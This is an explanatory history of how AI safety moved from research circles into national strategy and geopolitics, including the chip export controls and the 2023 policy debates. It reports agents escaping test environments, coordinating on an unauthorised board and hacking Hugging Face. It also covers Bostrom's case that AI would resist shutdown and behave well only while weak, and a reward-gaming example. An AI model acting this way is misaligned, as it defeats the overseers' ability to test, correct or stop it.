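# How AI safety entered geopolitical strategy and national policy

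## What AI safety means and how an issue enters national strategy

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Researchers wrote about it for years before governments paid much attention, and the first officials to consider the more extreme concerns mostly set them aside. By late 2026, foreign ministers and heads of state were discussing AI safety.

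The White House set out its early official view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates American science policy. The Council concluded that concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, "should have little impact on current policy". In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also discussed superintelligent machines in *AI in the UK* (2018) but judged the real risks "far more mundane". The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, quickly objected to that judgement in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), but such objections were unusual.

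Members of the same House debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026. One of them quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, as the Center on International Cooperation noted in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council had debated AI in general before, including in September 2025, according to a United Nations record.

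In 2016, the White House council reasoned that a government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with present security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the rest. The council's cover letter said machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. Given that forecast, the argument mostly works, but it fails once the two beliefs call for different policies. For example, a government that expects AI systems to escape control will want to test for this before release, while one that thinks the idea is fiction will see such testing only as a delay.

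### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

In cases of misuse, an AI system works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 independent experts, says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

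In a malfunction, the system gets something wrong without anyone intending harm. The National Science and Technology Council gave a medical example from 2016. An AI system that looked for cancer in images of lymph node cells was wrong in 7.5% of cases, compared with 3.5% for a human pathologist and 0.5% for the two together.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest case came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation took this account from a UN scientific panel. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had stated, based on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The July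 escape considerably weakens that judgement but may not overturn it, because the report reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control.

Misuse, malfunctions and loss of control require different remedies. A developer can fight misuse by restricting access, but this fails for open-weight models because anyone can download their trained parameters and nobody can recall them. Engineers reduce malfunctions through testing, which helps less with loss of control because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Preventing loss of control depends on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, and on keeping a working way to shut it down. A politician can also worry a great deal about misuse by enemies while dismissing loss of control, and much of the later politics is hard to follow without knowing this.

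Experts do not all classify AI risks the same way. The international report lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside wrong answers and bad code. It also includes a group of "systemic" risks, such as lost jobs, which fall outside AI safety in the sense used here. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led study with foreign contributors, sorts risks into five groups, puts loss of control under "catastrophic and existential" risks, and leaves out military uses. Two governments can therefore both endorse "AI safety" and mean rather different things by it.

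### Cost, shared interest or reason for denial

A state that takes these risks seriously still has to decide what they mean for its rivals. Suppose, as a toy model, that two states each choose whether to test their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) thoroughly or skip the tests to gain time. Let *V* be both the value of a lead to the state that gains it and the amount the other state loses by falling behind. Let *p* be the extra chance of disaster that each state adds by skipping the tests, and *C* the damage from a disaster, which falls on both.

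A self-interested state skips the tests whenever *V* is larger than *p* × *C*, whatever the other state does. But if both skip them, neither gains a lead, and each faces an extra expected loss of about 2 × *p* × *C*.

So a government that puts *p* close to zero sees safety only as a disadvantage in a race. A government that thinks *p* × *C* is larger than *V* will test even when its rival does not. Between these cases, both states would gain from an agreement to test but would be tempted to cheat, so any negotiation depends on verification. Nobody can measure *p*, and in practice companies do most of the racing, but the pressure is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how the pace of development pushes developers to put speed ahead of risk management. In the Lords debate published on Parallel Parliament, a speaker complained that among AI companies "caution has been thrown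 to the wind".

The case for treating safety as a shared interest depends on *C* falling on everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that competing countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before, as Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Contributors to the World Internet Conference make a more practical argument, that countries should report AI incidents jointly so they can learn from each other's failures. In the model, an incident report lowers *p* and gives away very little of *V*, so incident-sharing is a likely first agreement between rivals. This is roughly what happened in September 2026, when the United States rejected "global governance" of AI but still made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

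A government may also conclude that the danger lies in what its rival would do with advanced AI. It then tries to keep the rival from having it, mainly through export controls, which restrict the sale of goods or technology, here chiefly AI chips, to other countries. Keeping AI from a rival can improve safety, since a state with a long lead can use some of that lead for testing. It can also backfire, because a country that cannot buy chips has good reason to see talk of safety as a cover for containment, and it will bring that suspicion to any negotiation over testing.

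*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes export controls as strategic logic that governments impose on commerce, and argues that technical cooperation on AI may continue for a long time alongside strategic rivalry. As a precedent, it cites a 2020 study by the political scientist Tom Casier, who found that the European Union and Russia maintained trade and energy ties through a deep political crisis. European governments cut much of that trade after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which weakens the precedent. Cooperation of this kind seems able to survive hostility only up to a point, and the same could well be true of AI incident-sharing.

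### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of when governments pay attention to an issue in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He started from the "garbage can" model, a 1972 theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers "looking for work" move separately and meet partly by chance, according to Brookings's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

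Kingdon divided this messy process into three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as the government's business, often because of a dramatic event or complaints about an existing programme. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists keep working on whether or not anyone is paying attention. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. Occasionally the three meet in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. Specialists need to have solutions ready beforehand, because attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone has used them. The Commons Library, in *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, lists the usual reasons: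 the crisis passes, a key person leaves, the problem seems fixed, or no single proposal wins out.

The AI debate of 2016 fits this picture well, because specialists had proposals but there was no recognised problem. MIRI, a research institute that worked on superintelligence, published a digest titled *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It includes a submission from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group, which offered the White House four "shovel ready" research topics, one of them on making sure people can halt an AI system in an emergency. But the main American association of AI researchers wrote that most of its field was sceptical of superintelligence, and President Obama told *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off.

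Kingdon's account therefore predicts that attention to AI safety will rise in jumps after visible events rather than smoothly as the technology improves. It also predicts that governments will turn to proposals that specialists wrote earlier, perhaps for a somewhat different danger, and that attention can fall while the evidence of risk is still growing if an election brings in people with other priorities. The last prediction is the most useful because it contradicts the simpler theory that governments respond to the size of the risk.

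### Securitisation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the core of the Copenhagen School, argues that people make an issue a matter of security by talking about it in a certain way. Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. It starts with a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. As they put it, "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in *Securitisation Theory*, E-International Relations).

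Securitisation begins when someone with standing, usually a leader or a senior official, declares that a threat endangers the survival of some "referent object", such as a nation or a species, and that only immediate and extraordinary action will save it. This declaration, called a securitising move, succeeds if the audience accepts it, and officials can then act outside the ordinary rules. Desecuritisation returns the issue to normal politics. A known weakness of the original theory, noted in *Conceptualizing Security* (E-International Relations), is that the audience simply gives or refuses its consent. For AI, the audience includes legislatures, allies and some very rich companies, which also bargain.

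By this standard, the warnings of the mid-2010s were a securitising move that failed. Some people talked about human extinction, but their audience did not accept it as a threat. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, for example, told the White House that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", in a submission that MIRI reprinted.

The theory's predictions about a successful move depend heavily on the referent object. If leaders say that AI threatens humanity, the natural exceptional measure is cooperation with rivals, or a halt. If they say that a rival's AI threatens the nation, exceptional measures mean secrecy, export controls and haste. Both count as securitisation, and the second may well make AI less safe. In Max's example of the national kind, American officials present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security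 threat, and European firms may or may not agree.

A single crisis could fit both Kingdon's model and securitisation, but they explain different responses to it. If the crisis leads to an ordinary statute after the usual hearings and lobbying, Kingdon's model covers it and securitisation adds little. If officials bypass the legislature, or transfer the subject from regulators to security agencies, the Copenhagen School's theory of securitisation explains it better. If leaders speak of existential threats but then do nothing unusual, the attempt at securitisation has failed.

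### Four measures of prominence

It is easy to announce that AI safety has "arrived", so it helps to settle beforehand what would count as evidence.

Attention in speeches is the easiest thing to count. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) gives figures from Khalilur Rahman, President of the UN General Assembly, for the General Debate of September 2026. AI was raised by 128 of the 194 speakers, about two in three, up from five in 2022, and more of them raised it than climate change or human rights. The 2022 debate came just before the release of ChatGPT that November, so almost any comparison with that year shows a steep rise. More importantly, Rahman counted all mentions of AI, and many delegates wanted to know who would benefit from it and who would get access, so his count is only an upper limit for attention to safety.

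Creating and funding institutions takes more commitment than making statements. Relevant evidence includes whether a country has a safety institute (a government body that tests frontier models) and what staff, budget and legal power to demand access that institute has. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. This suggests that governments find it easier to set up a body than to supply it with information it can check. The assessment does not cover military AI, and public information will not show what security agencies spend.

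Leaders have little time when they meet, so putting an issue on the agenda is evidence that they consider it a priority. A passing remark by a president is weak evidence, a formal agenda item is stronger, and a commitment in a joint written statement is stronger still. The item also has to concern safety, since leaders can discuss AI and cover only chips and investment. Hosts also have a lot of influence over the agenda. France used its turn in the Security Council presidency to call the 2026 meeting, so the meeting is stronger evidence of France's priorities than of other countries'.

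Binding obligations are the hardest test. In early 2026 most risk management still relied on voluntary commitments, which are public promises by companies that no law enforces. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while only a small number of regulatory regimes had begun to turn such practices into law. To count as binding, a rule should be in force, state a duty, give somebody the power to punish a breach, and identify the models it covers. Legislators often identify these models with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The World Internet Conference prefers to define the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold. This definition follows the technology better but leaves a company unsure, before it trains a model, whether the law will apply.

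This last measure is misleading when applied to export controls. They are binding and often strict, but they require chip-makers to turn away some customers and do not require any developer to test a model. They are therefore good evidence that a government thinks AI matters, but not that it cares about safety.

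## Long-term risk and rivalry with China as separate debates, 2014–2022

Between 2014 and 2022, some researchers warned governments that people might lose control of very capable AI. Over the same years, defence officials and technology executives warned that the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. The two groups rarely worked together, and the US government did far more about competition with China than about the risk of losing control of AI.

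### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the researchers' appeals

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for long-term risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine about as good as people at AI research could help design a better machine, which could help design a better one still, so ability might quickly go far beyond the human level. He also argued that intelligence does not bring good aims with it, and that a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. Whatever its goal, the system would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, because it could achieve little once off. It might also behave well while weak and stop once nobody could correct it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. He concluded that researchers had to solve the problem of controlling such a machine before anyone built one.

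Many critics attacked the idea of a sudden take-off. The National Science and Technology Council called explosive growth "far from certain" and thought it just as plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually, even after it passed the human level. Slow growth would give governments time to anticipate problems, but Bostrom's points about goals and switching off apply whether a system takes days or decades to arrive.

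Bostrom had also studied competition in a 2013 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, which modelled a race where teams can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each team knows about the others' progress. But the teams in the model were unnamed, and a defence ministry would have found little in it to act on.

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, then appealed to other scientists in an open letter, issued after a conference it held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Elon Musk, who had attended the conference, announced $10 million for research grants on 15 January, according to the campaign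 group Stop Killer Robots. The letter now has over 11,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and called for research to that end. It referred to danger only as "potential pitfalls" and asked nothing of governments. Its mildness probably explains why such a wide range of people signed it. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction risk for years; Yann LeCun, who later became a leading sceptic of that risk; and Jen-Hsun Huang of Nvidia, whose chips American export rules would later keep out of China. A signature was therefore weak evidence that someone accepted Bostrom's argument, but the letter made the subject respectable among computer scientists.

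Researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017 produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements. One is that systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". Another is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and a third is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Rivalry between countries over AI in general comes up only in the last principle, which is that superintelligence should benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". The principles do not specify who would enforce this if a state disagreed.

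California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) described the support as unanimous, and LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records a 39–0 vote in the state Senate on 30 August. The measure was easy to support because it was a resolution, which states an opinion and places no duty on anyone.

### The White House reports of October 2016

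The Obama administration had by then given long-term risk serious attention. It held a workshop on AI safety and control in June 2016 and asked the public for advice, which brought 161 responses. Respondents were divided, as MIRI's selection shows. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public money could help researchers work on alignment before serious problems occurred. A Boeing employee thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The US Chamber of Commerce said that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood the technology, since AI operates within the limits people set. The main association of AI researchers doubted superintelligence but wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control.

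Some who doubted superintelligence still cared about safety, and the White House took a similar line. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy and "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". President Obama told *Wired* that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, but thought that future generations might have to deal with it.

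The council's own evidence gave more reason for concern than its conclusion suggested. It cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Yet in the cover letter discussed in the previous section, the council called such AI very unlikely within 20 years, or by 2036. Someone who accepted both estimates would have to place nearly all of that 50% probability in the four years after 2036. The council did warn that such forecasts were highly uncertain, and the long history of over-optimism about AI supported its view. Still, half the surveyed researchers saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI within about 24 years, and that risk deserved more than a recommendation to monitor milestones.

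The council was stricter about present-day safety. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if its developers could not justify confidence that it was safe and controllable. It illustrated the difficulty with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the June workshop and later co-founded Anthropic. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. This everyday example shows the same gap between a stated goal and an intended one that troubled Bostrom. But the council created no test or regulator, and left safety engineering to professionals and their societies.

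The companion research plan went closest to Bostrom's worry. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, made safety and security one of seven strategies. A single paragraph under that heading deals with "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It starts from the possibility that systems will one day rewrite their own software, and asks for research on four things:

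- ways for a system to check that its behaviour still matches its designers' original goals
- confinement, so that a system cannot get out while people are evaluating it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

Confinement failed almost ten years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. The plan's references include the 2015 open letter and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI, so the researchers' appeal had reached federal planners in under two years. But the plan set no research agenda for individual agencies, leaving each to follow its own priorities within its own budget. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the plan did not require agencies to redirect any of that money.

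Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the White House report's comparison of AI with mobile computing and suggested comparing AI with the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain instead.

China played little part in either debate at the White House in 2016. The council advised the government to monitor AI in other countries, but it listed only Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy, not China, as countries with which American officials had discussed AI. The research plan did note that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning.

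### AlphaGo, China's plan and Putin's remark

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. American planners were impressed but calm. NITRD treated AlphaGo as narrow AI, useful only for the task it was built for, and pointed out that a person would need hundreds of years to play as many games as AlphaGo had needed for training.

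Chinese officials drew a different lesson. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, later wrote that over 280 million people in China had watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol, and called the match the country's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the *New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians. These accounts are decent evidence that AlphaGo made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government, though ministries already had AI programmes and might have produced a national plan anyway.

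The State Council, China's cabinet, published that plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. It set targets for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The plan also had passages on safety, which got little notice in Washington.

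American readers focused on the dates. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, and stressed that this was the Chinese government's own timetable. He overstated the 2025 target, which covers only some technologies, and treated an aim as a forecast. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, made a more careful comparison in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He scored both countries on hardware, data, research and companies, and gave China 17 points and the United States 33. The scores depend on how each factor is weighted, but a gap of about two to one was hard to reconcile with talk of imminent defeat.

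On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In the same talk he said that no one should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia had a small AI industry, so his remark about ruling the world was poor evidence of Russian strength, but Americans who wanted more spending on AI quoted it for years.

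Musk answered within days that national competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He was one of the few prominent people who spoke in both debates, and he briefly connected them by treating the race itself as the danger. Most of the officials who quoted Putin's remark took it as a reason to compete harder.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress gave this view an official body in 2018, when section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advance AI for American security and defence. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners (The Washington Times, 2021). Schmidt was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other 13 included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle,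 and Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Several commissioners' companies stood to gain from higher federal spending on AI, which is a reason to discount their urgency a little.

The commission included people who knew about safety. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had signed the 2015 open letter. Andrew Moore, then at Google, had told the White House workshop in 2016 that extensive testing was the best protection against unintended outcomes. Jason Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute before he ran the intelligence agencies' research arm. The commission was a good opportunity for insiders like these to bring long-term risk into American security policy.

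The commission adopted its report on 1 March 2021. The chairs wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could surpass the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. Its many recommendations included doubling non-defence spending on AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and making the armed forces ready for AI by 2025. It proposed a council under the vice president to direct technology strategy and a new academy to train digital staff for the government. It also recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and coordinate with allies on export controls for advanced chip-making equipment.

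Safety received much less space. Of the 16 chapters in NSCAI's *The Final Report*, one covers whether AI systems are reliable and another covers autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare. The executive summary has one four-sentence paragraph on reliability and does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Inside Defense noted at the time that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China.

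NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argued that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. On this reasoning, unreliable AI was a problem largely because it would slow adoption. That is a sound argument for testing a targeting system, but it gives no reason to test for a danger that customers cannot see, or to hold back a system that works very well and is hard to control.

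Even the language of alignment had a different use. NSCAI's *Key Considerations* (2020), earlier guidance for federal agencies, has a section on aligning systems with "American values and the rule of law". It also covers matching a system's behaviour to the objectives its engineers specify, a problem safety researchers would have recognised. But neither discussion requires the reader to consider whether a very capable system might resist correction.

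The commission came closest to recognising a shared interest with rivals in its recommendations on nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm that only people can authorise their use, to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, and to find venues where competitors could discuss how AI affects stability in a crisis. It rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. The commissioners saw that a race could end badly for everyone, but they were mostly concerned about an accidental war.

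### The chip controls of 7 October 2022

The first strict rules to come out of the rivalry with China were on chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies designed the best of them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to these processors and to the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes the main parts of the rules.

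Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips, or computers that contained them. The rule also covered some chips that foreign factories made with American technology, because buyers could otherwise order from factories outside the United States. The bureau restricted chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips. Such chips could be sold without a licence for about a year, until the department tightened the rule.

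A separate part of the rules required suppliers to get a licence before sending equipment to any plant in China that made chips beyond certain limits. Americans also needed a licence to help such a plant.

| Type of chip | Where the factory controls began |
|---|---|
| Logic chips with non-planar transistors | 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM, for working memory | 18 nanometres half-pitch, or less |
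| NAND flash, for storage | 128 layers or more |

For Chinese-owned plants officials would presume that the answer was no. They would decide case by case for plants that multinationals owned.

The official reasons concerned China's use of the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, China used advanced computing to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses, and build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, added that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and used these capabilities to monitor its own citizens. China's 2017 plan had become part of the case for American controls. The announcement did not mention accidents or loss of control.

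At a briefing on 13 October, officials also tied the new rules to a broader aim from a 16 September speech, in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips (Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). Sullivan said that the old approach of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times. Only 18 months before, the commission had asked for a lead of at least two generations. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) called the rules a "sweeping change" and a new approach to "technology containment".

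Under the Copenhagen School's theory, this looks like successful securitisation, with the nation as the thing under threat. The limits on manufacturing equipment took effect the day the bureau filed the rule, and the public could comment only afterwards. American export rules often skip prior comment, so the procedure was less exceptional than it sounds. But it was exceptional for the United States to set out to hold back a whole field of another country's technology, including civilian uses.

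A lead over China in AI helps safety only if someone uses some of the extra time for testing, and in October 2022 no American law or official programme required any company to do so.

### Early links between the two debates

A few people had been connecting the two debates. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, studied how the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews her 2015 study, which found that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success. In a 2017 study for Matheny's intelligence research agency, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan examined how Washington had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They drew three goals for AI policy: preserve American leadership, support peaceful use and reduce catastrophic risk. As Hatz summarises it, the study put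 leadership and catastrophe in one framework, which hardly any official document did at the time.

The link gained a permanent institution in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded work on long-term AI risk for several years, gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny was its first director. CSET translated Chinese documents, counted AI talent and mapped the supply chain for chips, and its analysts recommended controls on chip-making equipment. Most of this work was about competition, but some was about the safety of AI systems.

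The centre's staff mattered at least as much as its papers. Matheny sat on the NSCAI while he ran CSET, and took senior technology posts in the White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET alumnus, ran the technology directorate at the National Security Council when the administration wrote the chip controls. People who knew the safety arguments had therefore reached positions of influence before ChatGPT existed. But rivalry with China is enough to explain the controls, so these appointments don't show that the safety arguments caused them. People later disputed how much influence the money had bought.

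Governments also agreed on some language about AI safety. In May 2019 the 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and six other countries adopted a set of AI principles. One principle was that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. A month later the G20, which includes both the United States and China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text, including the one on safety.

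The agreement was weak because the principles were not binding. They also came from a different tradition than the fear of superintelligence. Hatz traces the OECD principles and the European Union's AI Act to frameworks such as product safety law and responsible innovation, while proposals about catastrophic risk tended to borrow from nuclear arms control. Product safety rules concern whether a product is safe in the uses its maker can foresee, while Bostrom worried about a system that does things its maker did not foresee and cannot undo.

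Britain's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 made that worry part of government policy. In it, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Three years earlier, the House of Lords committee had called the real risks far more mundane. Few if any other governments had included such a statement in a national strategy.

It was one sentence in a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower", and most of the plan dealt with skills, investment and adoption. Ministers also told the Office for AI, a small unit that coordinated policy across departments, to arrange an assessment of long-term safety risks. Officials were to ask security agencies and researchers what the government could do about catastrophic risks, but none of this work required companies to test their models.

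## How ChatGPT and public warnings brought AI risk to heads of government, November 2022 to October 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later President Biden signed an order requiring American companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Britain's prime minister and the UN Security Council had also taken up AI risk by then.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the call for a pause

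Researchers had worked with language models similar to ChatGPT for years, but few politicians had used one. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that Congress could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (official record, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March 2023. Sam Altman said at the same hearing that the company had spent over six months testing it before release, partly with outside experts, although no law required this. Other developers soon built a program on GPT-4, called Auto-GPT, that could access the internet directly and write source code, so OpenAI's tests could hardly have covered everything people would do with the model.

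The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after GPT-4's release, was much bolder than the group's 2015 open letter. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if companies did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

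Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the letter's first 1,100 signatories. The total later passed 31,000, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Musk was soon reported to be backing his own ChatGPT competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). This made it easy to dismiss the letter as a way to slow down rivals.

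No leading company paused and no government ordered a moratorium. Biden told his science advisers on 4 April that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous. The letter called for a pause that included "all key actors" but did not explain how anyone would check whether a Chinese laboratory had paused. An American official who worried about China could not agree to a pause without knowing that.

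The letter's other requests had more success. It asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, outside audits and liability for harm. Biden's October order had provisions on both computing power and watermarks. Other people had proposed the same measures, so the letter only partly explains their inclusion. Kingdon's account predicts roughly this outcome, in which officials pass over a dramatic demand and take up proposals that specialists have already developed.

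### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the research on neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. No organisation arranged his warning, and he did not call for any particular law. He had not signed the March letter, but *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he thought companies should not scale up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He also worried about fake images and text, lost jobs and misuse by "bad actors".

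Until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but he now thought it might take 20 years or less. One of the field's founders now disagreed with the White House's 2016 forecast that such AI was very unlikely within 20 years.

Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which "has acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Because he had just stopped working on Google's AI, it was hard to accuse him of advertising it. Three days after the interview, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company at the White House and told them they were responsible for making their products safe. Officials must have planned most of that meeting before Hinton spoke, so the meeting is weak evidence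 of his influence.

There is better evidence that academics led the wider debate, at least in Sweden. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14, although parties have traditionally led public opinion in Sweden.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May

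A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the hearing at which Altman and Hawley spoke. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. An AI program had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

Altman asked for regulation and suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. He also said the United States could set standards that other countries would follow, because it had power over the companies and the supply of chips. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the industry, said the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us." He wanted a cabinet-level body and a safety review before release, similar to a clinical trial.

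Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Altman and Marcus agreed at once, but Christina Montgomery of IBM did not. She wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she thought existing regulators could handle most of it. Dick Durbin, the committee's chair, could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

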